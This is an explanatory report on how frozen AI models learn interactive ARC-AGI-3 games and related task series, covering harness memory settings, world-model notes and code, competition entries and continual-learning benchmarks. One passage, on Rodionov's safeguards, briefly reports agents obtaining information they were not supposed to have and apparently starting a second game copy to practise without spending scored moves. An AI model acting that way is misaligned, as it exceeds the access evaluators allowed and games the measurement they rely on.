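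The harness may have caused some of these failures. When OpenAI staff later examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they traced much of its confusion to the loss of its earlier reasoning after each move. A model that loses its reasoning this way could well name the right idea and then fail to act on it, as GPT-5.5 did. This is a less convincing explanation for Opus's error in ka59, where a wrong belief carried over into the next level. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation studied it in a separate "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe its thinking, which may have changed how it played.

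### Rules in shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's notes look very different. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length and rotate, it condensed what it knew into a kind of algebra. ARC Prize published several examples:

- `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` records the current level, a rotation and the lengths of the mechanisms, which it identified by colour number.
- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` lists which cell to click for each operation.
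- `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan, with the steps in order.

Together, these notes describe the current state, the available operations and what each operation changes, which is most of what a world model needs. A model with this information can work out where a sequence of clicks would lead before making any of them, but Opus never did this in cd82.

In wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the turn, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. The same key may have a different effect depending on each of these details, so a note such as "the key picks things up" would be incomplete.

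A less developed form of this behaviour had appeared before. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 had translated games into algebraic notation and written its own equations for reflections. The foundation says other models have kept similar notes, but that Astra's were unusually precise and dense with information.

When the foundation let Astra write and run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra turned its rules into software. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A further program, `sync_state.py`, compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Such a check could have shown that Opus's teleportation theory in ka59 was wrong, because a wrong rule eventually leads to a wrong prediction of the screen.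 The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

It is less clear how much the shorthand contributed to the scores. The foundation did not report a test in which Astra had to play without it, so the precise notes may have helped Astra play well, or Astra may have written them because it already understood the game. The provider adapter also hides the reasoning it preserves, so the published notes show only part of how Astra achieved its near-perfect scores.

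The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he saw the notes as support for that position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "extraordinarily vindicating", but added that the key question was how robust the capability was, and that nobody knew. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. Without those details, the vindication is hard to assess. Marcus has argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods. The notes show that Astra can write and use symbols, but not whether it has a separate symbolic component or is a language model that has become good at taking notes.

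### Did developers train for this kind of game?

Even when the test games are secret, a developer can train a model on large numbers of similar artificial games, as the foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says only that the official leaderboard will discount it "to the extent possible".

Anthropic had the opportunity to train Opus 5 on similar puzzles, because three games had been public since July 2025 and the full format since March 2026. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have collected examples of good exploration and recovery from mistakes in such puzzles, then rewarded the model for behaving that way. Anthropic had not explained the improvement, so this was speculation, but an independent test gave it some support.

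Guanghan Ning maintains a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, roughly level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

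In the puzzle where Opus 5 guessed correctly before its first move, it must have relied on prior knowledge, because it had not yet played. That knowledge could have come from ordinary video games rather than imitations of ARC-AGI-3.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may be a poor test of novelty, and that a bad result on one unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness too, but they were much smaller. He expected progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress on coding tests, where developers first mastered the most prominent benchmarks and the skill then spread as researchers added harder and more varied cases.

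Even a model trained heavily on similar games would be learning during a new one. Training might have taught it to try each button once, look for matching shapes and write down what changed, much as LaMer trained a small model to treat its first attempt as an experiment, but it would still have to find out what the buttons do in this particular game. Its ability to learn might be narrow, because such habits might fail in an environment that doesn't resemble a puzzle game. The Witness results are for Opus 5, so they don't show how far this applies to GPT-6 Astra or the November models, whose scores are much higher.

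### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. A tester tried about nine games in a session, so the figure describes the panel's combined results rather than a typical person's score. It is also partly a result of selection, since the foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished.

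Using the official logs, OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making the human standard look easier to match, but ARC Prize's own data are consistent with the estimate. Its published results for the 25 public games total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only two of 12 finished sp80. Testers still earn credit for the levels they complete in an unfinished game, so an average score slightly above the completion rate is plausible.

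These figures make the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and people look much smaller than it did in the July results. The model's July score of 7.8%, compared with 100% for humans, came from the harder hidden games and a harness that discarded its reasoning. On the public games, with its reasoning preserved, OpenAI measured 38.3% and estimated that the average tester scored 48%, a gap of about ten points instead of more than ninety.

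The human average may also understate what people can do. Testers could play a game for 20 minutes before staff prompted them to finish, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. Many people evidently gave up early, and because they were paid for each game they completed, they had a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded the most extreme cases of early quitting. In the game cd82, eight of 11 people finished all six levels, and two of the other three never got past the second. ARC Prize concluded that the main difficulty was understanding the game at the start, and more patience might have helped with that.

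Even so, people are no longer far ahead on these games. GPT-6 Astra beat the median successful player on nearly every level of the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones. That is a higher standard than the average tester met. However, it used the provider adapter, and the foundation holds that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, which no model has yet done.

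### Small worlds with fixed rules

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One press can therefore show a player what would take many trials to learn if results were random, as they are when comparing the payouts of two slot machines. In ls20, a player who sees a move transform the symbol can count on that move transforming it in the same way under the same conditions.

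Other features of the games make learning easier. The game doesn't change while the player thinks, and some games let the player undo a mistake. Finishing a level confirms that the player has reached the goal, even if, as in ka59, it doesn't confirm the player's theory of how to reach it. A new employee learning how an office works gets few signals this clear, and the office may change before the employee understands it.

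The ARC Prize foundation acknowledges most of these limits. In its September analysis, it wrote that Astra had met the benchmark's standard of efficiently building causal models of new environments and reaching goals without specific instructions. It called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It noted that the games have a narrow format and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

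Earlier in the year, the foundation had argued that failures in the games would reappear when agents met unfamiliar websites and company software. An agent that can't revise a wrong theory in a simple, predictable game will probably struggle to do so in a workplace too. Success in the games is a less reliable guide, because it shows only that an agent can revise its theories when the evidence is clean, and workplace evidence is often incomplete or contradictory.

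Marcus expected the same division. He called success on the benchmark impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and thought performance would be best in domains where a system can check its answers. He called his assessment very tentative because he wrote it on the day the foundation published its analysis and had not had early access to the model.

The year's results in mathematics fit that expectation so far. According to Faisal, the foundation argued that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, drew on the same goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration as the games. This is evidence that such abilities matter well beyond small puzzles. But mathematics also has fixed rules and exact checks, and a prover doesn't have to discover the axioms by experiment, so the proof is weak evidence that models can learn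 how an unfamiliar and unreliable environment works.

The foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. The test will focus on inventing new ideas. This is a different problem from learning in a noisy or changing world, and a model could make progress on one without the other.

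## How much does adaptation depend on what the model can remember?

A frozen model playing a game can use only what its harness puts into its context at each move. Researchers can therefore test how much memory helps by keeping the model and the games the same and changing what the harness carries from one move to the next. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in a harness that used two settings from OpenAI's own products. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens in the second harness.

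Two settings affect what the model can remember. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in its context after it acts. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary once the context fills up, whereas the official harness deleted the oldest messages.

### One turn under each setting

Suppose the model is playing cd82. It has pressed ACTION3 once and seen the container turn. In the official harness, its next turn would go roughly like this:

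1. The model receives the recent screens, its past moves and the brief notes it wrote beside them.
2. It reasons privately that the container must face the other way, which will take two more presses, and that it should then dip the container in the paint.
3. It outputs ACTION3 with a short note, such as "turning the container".
4. The harness carries out the move, adds the new screen to the history and discards the reasoning.

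On the next turn, the model can see that the container has moved again, but it no longer has its plan, so it has to make a new one, which may be different. If its reasoning is retained, the plan is still in its context, and the model can see that one press remains and make it with little further thought. OpenAI found that the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained.

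Deleting old messages can also remove information the model still needs. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the official limit of 175,000 characters holds at most 42 screens, and some levels take hundreds of moves. The screen that showed what ACTION3 does may be deleted before the level ends, and if no note mentions it, the model has to press the button again to find out. A summary can keep the rule in a few words. OpenAI set its own limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but nearly all the text consisted of screens, in which each character is one token, so the improvement didn't come from a larger window.

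In principle, a model can rederive discarded reasoning from the screens it was based on, but it can't recover a deleted observation by thinking again. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so we don't know how much of the 25-point gain came from avoiding repeated computation and how much from preserving information.

The drop in tokens does fit the idea that the model had been repeating its work. Suppose that understanding a game takes $R$ tokens and choosing a move takes $p$. Over $T$ moves, a model that has to understand the game afresh each time writes $T(R+p)$ tokens, while a model that keeps its understanding writes $R+Tp$. In a long game the ratio approaches

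$$\frac{R+p}{p},$$

which equals six when $R=5p$. Real play is messier, since understanding grows over time and the two versions make different numbers of moves.

### Astra's scores in two harnesses

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison itself, on the hidden semi-private games. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in its standard harness and in the provider adapter, which compacts long conversations as well as preserving hidden reasoning. The table gives each run's score, and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars:

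| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model scored higher at a lower cost with the adapter in every row. Part of the saving could have come from abandoning fewer games halfway, but ARC Prize found that the model also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

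Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter. Longer reasoning may partly make up for lost conclusions by letting the model work them out again, which isn't necessary when the model still has them. The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that extra effort had little room to raise them. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons longer needs fewer moves, and every move adds another screen to read.

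Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort (bottom row). This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation.

With no reasoning effort, the adapter should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the gap between the harnesses was 61.5 points, the second largest in the table. Keeping and compacting the rest of the conversation therefore probably accounted for much of the benefit, at least at that setting. Runs with each feature switched on separately would settle this, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published any.

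### Did the harness do the learning?

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) concludes from the table that the software around the model mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. If Constantin is right, the harness might be supplying the learning. OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from its July experiment, calling much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion "not inherent to the model itself". On that view, the model can learn, but a plain harness prevents it from doing so.

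In some systems, the harness provides learning that the language model does not. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes Reki, an entry in the ARC Prize 2026 competition that uses a hand-written rule to track clicks. If clicking a certain type of object never changes anything, the program stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. This rule lets the agent improve with experience without involving the language model.

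The provider adapter has no such rules or other information about games. It stores what the model has already seen and worked out. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the hidden ones. If the storage accounted for the learning, the weaker model should have benefited about as much. Astra also led 62.7% to 7.8% in the standard harness, where both models had to rely on their notes, so the harness can't explain that lead either. The choice of harness therefore explains much of the gap between Astra's two scores, but very little of the gap between Astra and its predecessor.

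OpenAI's account fits these results better, though it is too generous to the models. The standard harness allows notes, and a model that always wrote down what it would need later could play well in it. Models differ widely in how well they do this. In the figures Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are within three points of each other with their adapters, but about 20 points apart with only their own notes. Some of the best models are evidently still mediocre at deciding what to write down.

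The adapter seems the fairer test of whether a frozen model can learn a new game. The human testers kept their train of thought between key presses, and OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness is unfamiliar to the models. But on a job that lasts for weeks, no context window will hold everything, and a model that takes poor notes will lose information it needs.

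### Rules as text and rules as code

An agent that can save files must also choose what form its world model takes. It can describe the rules of a game in prose or write a program that predicts the next screen. A program is more precise, and the agent can test a plan in it without using any real moves. But a program takes effort to write, and a plan based on a faulty program may be worse than one based on a vague but correct description.

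Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent, each adding a requirement to the one before:

- The textual version has to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, and another that plans moves.
- The simplification version also gets regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
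- The verification version also has to reproduce everything it has seen so far, using templates and checking programs that Rodionov supplied.

All four versions ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run Python at any time. The textual version did not have to keep a working simulator, so Rodionov tested the value of a permanent program rather than the value of access to code. The agents carried no files over from one game to the next.

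In the replay check, the agent's program sets up the opening screen, applies the recorded actions one at a time, and must match every cell of each recorded screen. Suppose the container in a simplified cd82 starts facing up, and one press of ACTION3 leaves it facing right. The rules "ACTION3 makes a quarter-turn" and "ACTION3 points the container right" both pass the check. After a second press, the first rule predicts that the container will face down and the second that it will stay facing right, so the recorded screen rules out one of them. The check uses no extra moves in the real game, but it can only reject rules that conflict with what the agent has already seen. A program that passes may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't seen.

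Rodionov ran each version once on each of the 25 public games, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The scores are percentages on ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
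| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four rows and lowered the score by about two points on average. Adding prompts to simplify the program raised the score by about four points on average, although it hurt the weakest combination of model and effort. Rodionov had expected that risk, since an agent can damage its theory by repeatedly rewriting it before it is stable. The verification package added another four or five points and scored highest in every row. In two rows, though, it led the simplification version by less than two points, which could be luck with only one run per game. The package also combined the replay check with ready-made templates, so the check may not account for all of the improvement.

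The choice of model made a bigger difference. Averaged over the four versions, scores rose from 34.4% for GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5% for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. The agents had the same files, tools and instructions throughout, but the stronger model used them far better, which is more evidence against the claim that the learning comes from the harness.

Verification also used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the textual version, weighted by price, and it didn't prevent the agent from getting stuck on a bad idea. In the game r11l, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.8%, while the textual version scored 90.6%. In a run that Rodionov later discarded because the computer had restarted, the agent used 1,008 actions on an opening level that takes people 61. Rodionov then added a prompt for a struggling agent to consider what it may have overlooked.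 The score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, though Rodionov sped up the agent's game software at the same time.

### From 13% to 96% with the same weights

Rodionov repeated the comparison of the textual and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the textual version scored 96.0% and the verification version 98.8%. Both finished all 183 levels, and the textual version took 41% fewer actions than the total of the human baselines. At the next-lower effort setting, the textual version scored 92.3% and left five levels unfinished, while the verification version scored 99.0%. Verification therefore seems to matter less as the model gets stronger or thinks for longer. At maximum effort, it raised the score by less than three points and more than tripled token use.

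In OpenAI's July figures for the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. With the same weights, it reached 96.0% in Rodionov's simplest agent. Memory alone doesn't explain the second increase, because the agent could also run code, had instructions to build a world model, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. But nobody told it the rules of any game, so the official score greatly understated what the frozen model could work out for itself when it could store its findings and calculate with them.

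Other teams got similar scores from the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% for Schema, a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests it against the game's history and uses it to plan. If a game scored under 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the average even if the harness adds nothing. The software framework in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reached 85.1% for less than $20 per game. Its designers started with a system that had six specialised roles and a 4,690-line program for checking rules against past play, then reduced it to one agent with 50 lines of instructions and the framework's general tools.

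A program seems most useful when a level requires a search through many possibilities. *Schema* (2026), the paper about Zeng and colleagues' harness, describes a level with rules about how pieces connect. An agent that kept its theory in prose kept returning to those rules and needed 1,219 actions. The harness listed the arrangements that satisfied the rules and finished in 279. Rodionov's textual agents could write a short script for a search like this and discard it, which may be why a permanent program added so little for them.

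All of these teams used the public games, which were online before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have seen them in training. Rodionov took precautions, partly because of problems in earlier experiments. In one case an agent had obtained information it wasn't supposed to have, and in another an agent had apparently started a second copy of a game to practise without using up scored moves. Rodionov had responded by removing the games' names and every mention of ARC from the agent's files and by blocking web searches and second copies. The new study kept these protections, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens.

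### What the competition entries keep

The ARC Prize 2026 competition tests entries on hidden games under much tighter limits. Entries run on the competition platform Kaggle with a single graphics processor, nine hours of computing time and no internet access, so they can't use GPT-6 Astra or Claude and have to use open models small enough to run within those limits.

One of the most successful entries relies heavily on written records. Frieder (2026) describes it in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit the hardware. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available when the context window fills up and the agent has to start a new one. Without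 the list of rejected hypotheses, an agent that has lost its earlier context could use more moves testing an idea it had already disproved.

The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with its own notes in the standard harness, although the hidden games may have been different. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so anything the system learned about them was in its context and files. One submission switched to different weights after six hours, but those came from earlier reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent's play. Frieder credits the result to many choices in design and training, and the score alone doesn't show how much the files contributed.

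Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and Fields Model, Yi-Chia Chen's entry, came second. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won the first milestone prize in June with The Duck, which constantly deletes its oldest messages and keeps only its instructions and recent history, much as the official harness did. This win need not contradict OpenAI's findings, because The Duck plays through a live Python session, where variables last after the messages that created them are deleted. The agent can therefore keep what it has found in those variables.

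Tufa Labs found that The Duck did worse with hand-made tools than when the model was left to improvise. The third-placed entry in June, forge, had the option of generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but its best run had all of this turned off. Its author also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, which is another reason to be cautious about the scores near 100% on those games.

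Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best paper prize with a different solution to the problem of a full context window. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done, which the model searches with code. The record preserves details that a summary might omit, including ones that only become important 50 moves later, but the model has to realise that there is something worth looking for.

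Better memory doesn't guarantee better play. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the public games, points out that a change to the harness can correct a model's next move, or make it check its ideas more often, without helping it finish more levels. Longer descriptions take up context, checks take computing time, and exploratory moves lower the score. According to the paper's subtitle, the remaining problem is that the model "States the Rules but Skips the Test", and a file of saved rules is reliable only if the model has tested them well.

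The model also has to see the board correctly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits agents on these games more than planning does. Tufa Labs credited The Duck's gains to better base models and to giving the model pictures of the board as well as text. If an agent sees two touching objects as one, a perfect memory will preserve the error, and the agent will base every rule about that object on the error.

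## Do models improve from one related task to the next?

Rodionov's agents started each ARC-AGI-3 game with no files from the last one, so their scores measure how well a model learns a single game, but not whether what it learns helps it in later games. To test that, researchers give a frozen model a series of related tasks, or the same task several times, and let it keep some record of what happened.

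### Word games against people

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on two word games and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes/no questions to find a secret word from a fixed list of 157. In Who Is Undercover, all the players but one get the same secret word, and the other gets a related word. The players give one-sentence clues and then vote on who has the different word.

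Each model played five practice rounds and wrote a policy of about 250 tokens, which it kept in its context for 32 test rounds. In pilot runs, the policy had worked better than the full record of the practice rounds, which was 5,000 to 12,000 tokens long. For comparison, each model also played with a policy it had written from the rules alone and with one written by people.

In Twenty Questions, a model that names the word on question $r$ scores $1/\log_2(1+r)$ under the usual formula, so earlier answers score higher. Claude improved most, from 0.264 to 0.281, which is like naming the word on the 11th question instead of the 13th. A player who halved the list of possible words with every question would score a little over 0.3. Policies written from the rules alone lowered all three models' scores, by 9% to 48%, so the benefit came from the experience rather than from writing down a strategy.

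The evidence from Who Is Undercover is much weaker, because the reported improvements of 10% to 25% amount to no more than one extra win in 32 games. Claude won four games without a policy, five with the policy from its own experience and ten with the one it had written from the rules alone. All three models did best with policies written by people, so they could use good advice but didn't develop it from five rounds of play. On the mathematics problems, experience left Claude's score unchanged and lowered the other two models' scores by about three points.

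Wang and colleagues then ran Twenty Questions for 50 rounds, with the model updating its policies as it went, and plotted running averages for each model with and without experience. Claude took the lead within the first five rounds, but the gap later narrowed, so the later rounds must have added less than the early ones. GPT-4o showed only a slight benefit, and not until rounds 15 to 20. DeepSeek-V3 got worse after five rounds while its baseline held steady, perhaps because errors in its policies built up.

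Eight students played 20 rounds of the same game, and all of them finished with a higher average than Claude. The steadier players came close to perfect halving. Wang and colleagues also saw the students improve noticeably after a single game. This is better evidence of fast learning than the higher averages, which could just mean that the students were better from the start, but it comes from a small group playing one type of game.

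Reasoning models gained nothing from their own policies. In the game Who Is Undercover, the win rate of OpenAI's o1 fell from 30% to 20%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25% to zero. These rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 games, so o1 may have won only two fewer. Both are also among the earliest reasoning models.

### Replaying one adventure

A text adventure that restarts from the same position every time is easier to learn, because whatever worked before will work again. In EvoTest, by He and colleagues, one model plays an episode and another reads the whole transcript and revises the player for the next attempt. The second model can rewrite the player's instructions, record moves that worked, and change the player's settings and routines, but the weights stay frozen. The system won two games, Detective and Library, while the comparison methods, including ones that kept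 only reflections or memories, won none.

An agent can win this way by remembering a route that may be useless in a different adventure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sets a stricter standard for continual learning. The improvement must last through delays and interference from other tasks, be revisable when the world changes, and transfer beyond the episodes the agent remembers.

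### Four kinds of memory

Suppose an agent working through Continual Learning Bench's database questions has found which table holds the Electronics reviews. What happens to this knowledge depends on the agent's memory system:

1. **Full history.** The harness keeps every question, query and result in the context, so nothing disappears until the window is full. But the model has to find the relevant lines again in a growing mass of text.
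2. **A notepad.** The model updates a set of notes at each turn, and the harness places them at the start of the next one. Only what the model chose to write down survives, and a mistaken note comes back every time.
3. **Retrieved memories.** Mem0, a memory system from 2025, automatically extracts short statements at each step and stores them outside the context. Before the next step, it looks up the most relevant ones (ten, in this benchmark). The context stays short, but a useful fact may not come back if the new question doesn't resemble it.
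4. **A playbook.** Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), also from 2025, maintain a document of reusable strategies. ACE updates its playbook after each task. A lesson such as "check how each product group stores prices" could help with many questions, but a bad lesson can harm just as many.

Wang and colleagues used Dynamic Cheatsheet's procedure in their 50-round test, so DeepSeek-V3's decline may be an example of a playbook getting worse as the model revises it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in memories that a model has consolidated up to 100 times.

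### Six jobs with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench from six sequences of tasks, 301 in all. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that knowledge from early tasks would help later:

- **Database questions (40).** The agent can learn how the tables are arranged.
- **Bug reports (19).** Nine come from one Python project and ten from another. An agent that remembers where the main code is and how to run the tests needs fewer steps.
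- **Radio scans (90).** Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so the agent has to keep track of channels that it can't currently detect.
- **Disease studies (20).** Five studies of a fictional disease use different variable names and biased samples of patients. The agent must predict survival for 36 groups, including some that the current study didn't observe.
- **Poker hands (120).** The opponents follow fixed strategies with weaknesses the agent can exploit.
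- **Sales forecasts (12).** The agent predicts five years of sales for three furniture shops but sees only one shop's figures for the past year. The growth rates stay constant beneath the changing data.

In several of the sequences, the agent also has to handle changes. Besides adding the new column of Electronics prices, the database migration after question 20 moves the dates in Musical Instruments to separate year and month columns and blanks 30% of the old entries. It also renames the old table of product attributes, removes some of its rows, and replaces it with another table.

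Suppose question 25 asks for the average price in Electronics. An agent that relies on its memory queries the old price column once, gets a plausible number, answers wrongly and scores 0. An agent with no memory does better here than one with outdated memory. It might use three of its 15 exploratory queries to find both columns and work out which is current, then answer correctly and score $12/15$, or 0.8. The best approach is to remember the table, use one query to check its columns and use a second to get the answer, which scores $13/15$, or about 0.87.

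According to the paper, part of the challenge is noticing the migration. But in an August 2026 talk, Asawa said that the model is told about the migration and also learns when its answers are wrong. If so, the hard part is working out which of its old facts are still true.

### Plain history against memory systems

The table shows each system's normalised gain, the percentage of its possible improvement that it achieved by remembering earlier tasks. The figures for individual tasks are derived from the totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

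| Task | Sonnet 4.6, history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, history | GPT-5.4, notepad | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Database | 25 | 11 | 24 | 19 | 36 | 7 |
| Bug reports | 23 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 27 | 18 |
| Radio | 24 | 23 | 38 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Disease | 7 | 16 | −2 | −48 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales | 71 | 75 | 57 | 53 | 42 | 13 |
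| **Average** | **25.4** | **18.2** | **20.1** | **7.8** | **20.2** | **8.6** |
| Cost of a full run | $30 | $32 | $18 | $14 | $18 | $63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average of the 12 systems tested. ACE cost more than any other system and gained little. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 with GPT-5.4 was an exception in their results. It gained as much as plain history at the same cost, and did better on the database and the bug reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts its history as it grows. With Sonnet 4.6 it gained 23.9%, within the margin of error of the top score. It also did best on the database, earning 22.1 of 40 possible points, compared with 8.2 when it started each question afresh.

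Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the winning average. In that task, the agent's workspace carries over from one year to the next, so the agent can save old sales data and trained forecasting models as files. The high scores on that task may come as much from those files as from the memory systems.

In poker, memory could make results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) when it played every hand without memory, but only 115 with its notepad. This may be because advice about one opponent is wrong for another. For example, a large bet on a strong hand works well against a player who calls everything, but may scare off one who folds easily.

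The −48 for GPT-5.4's notepad on the disease studies is probably mostly noise. Without any memory, the four GPT-5.4 systems should perform about equally, but their baseline totals on this task ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24. Each baseline came from a single run, and the notepad's happened to be the highest. By late November 2026, the notepad's average gain on the public leaderboard was 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, and Claude Code was tied with Sonnet's plain history at 24.1%. The ranking of the closest systems is therefore unreliable, though ACE remained near the bottom.

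The leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, with no results for Anthropic's Fable models or GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's best score comes from a model released in February 2026, so current models may be able to score much higher.

### Recent cases and early beliefs

Agents often overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand for the same bed frame, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The true growth rates never changed, but the agent gave a single year's error more weight than its years of other evidence.

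Agents also kept wrong early beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. Asawa suggested that writing a belief into a file may make it harder to correct, because the model may rely on what it has already written. He offered this as an intuition, not a tested explanation for why plain history did so well.

Other agents had the right information but didn't use it. One agent had seen data on family history, protein levels and cognition in earlier disease studies, and its notes contained relevant evidence. The 15th study lacked those variables, and the agent decided that the 28 groups defined by them "don't apply here". It gave all 28 the same survival estimates and earned almost nothing.

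Researchers describe a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep and reuse what was learned before. Asawa and colleagues measured stability by the gain on the first task after each change of conditions, and plasticity by the gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet's notepad was the most stable system, while plain history and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE had almost no stability. However, these estimates rest on very few tasks. Only two of the 40 database questions count towards stability, and one is the first question, when the agent has nothing to remember.

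In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting more directly. They gave a frozen Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 training tasks and, after each block, tested it on separate tasks of every type, including types from earlier and later blocks. They compared three methods. ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves the one most similar to the current task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory files and the agent's control code.

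Two of the task types used the same software tools but required opposite habits. In the first, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, users supplied everything and the agent lost credit for asking needlessly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the agent's starting level:

| Method | First type, after its own block | First type, at the end | Second type, at the end |
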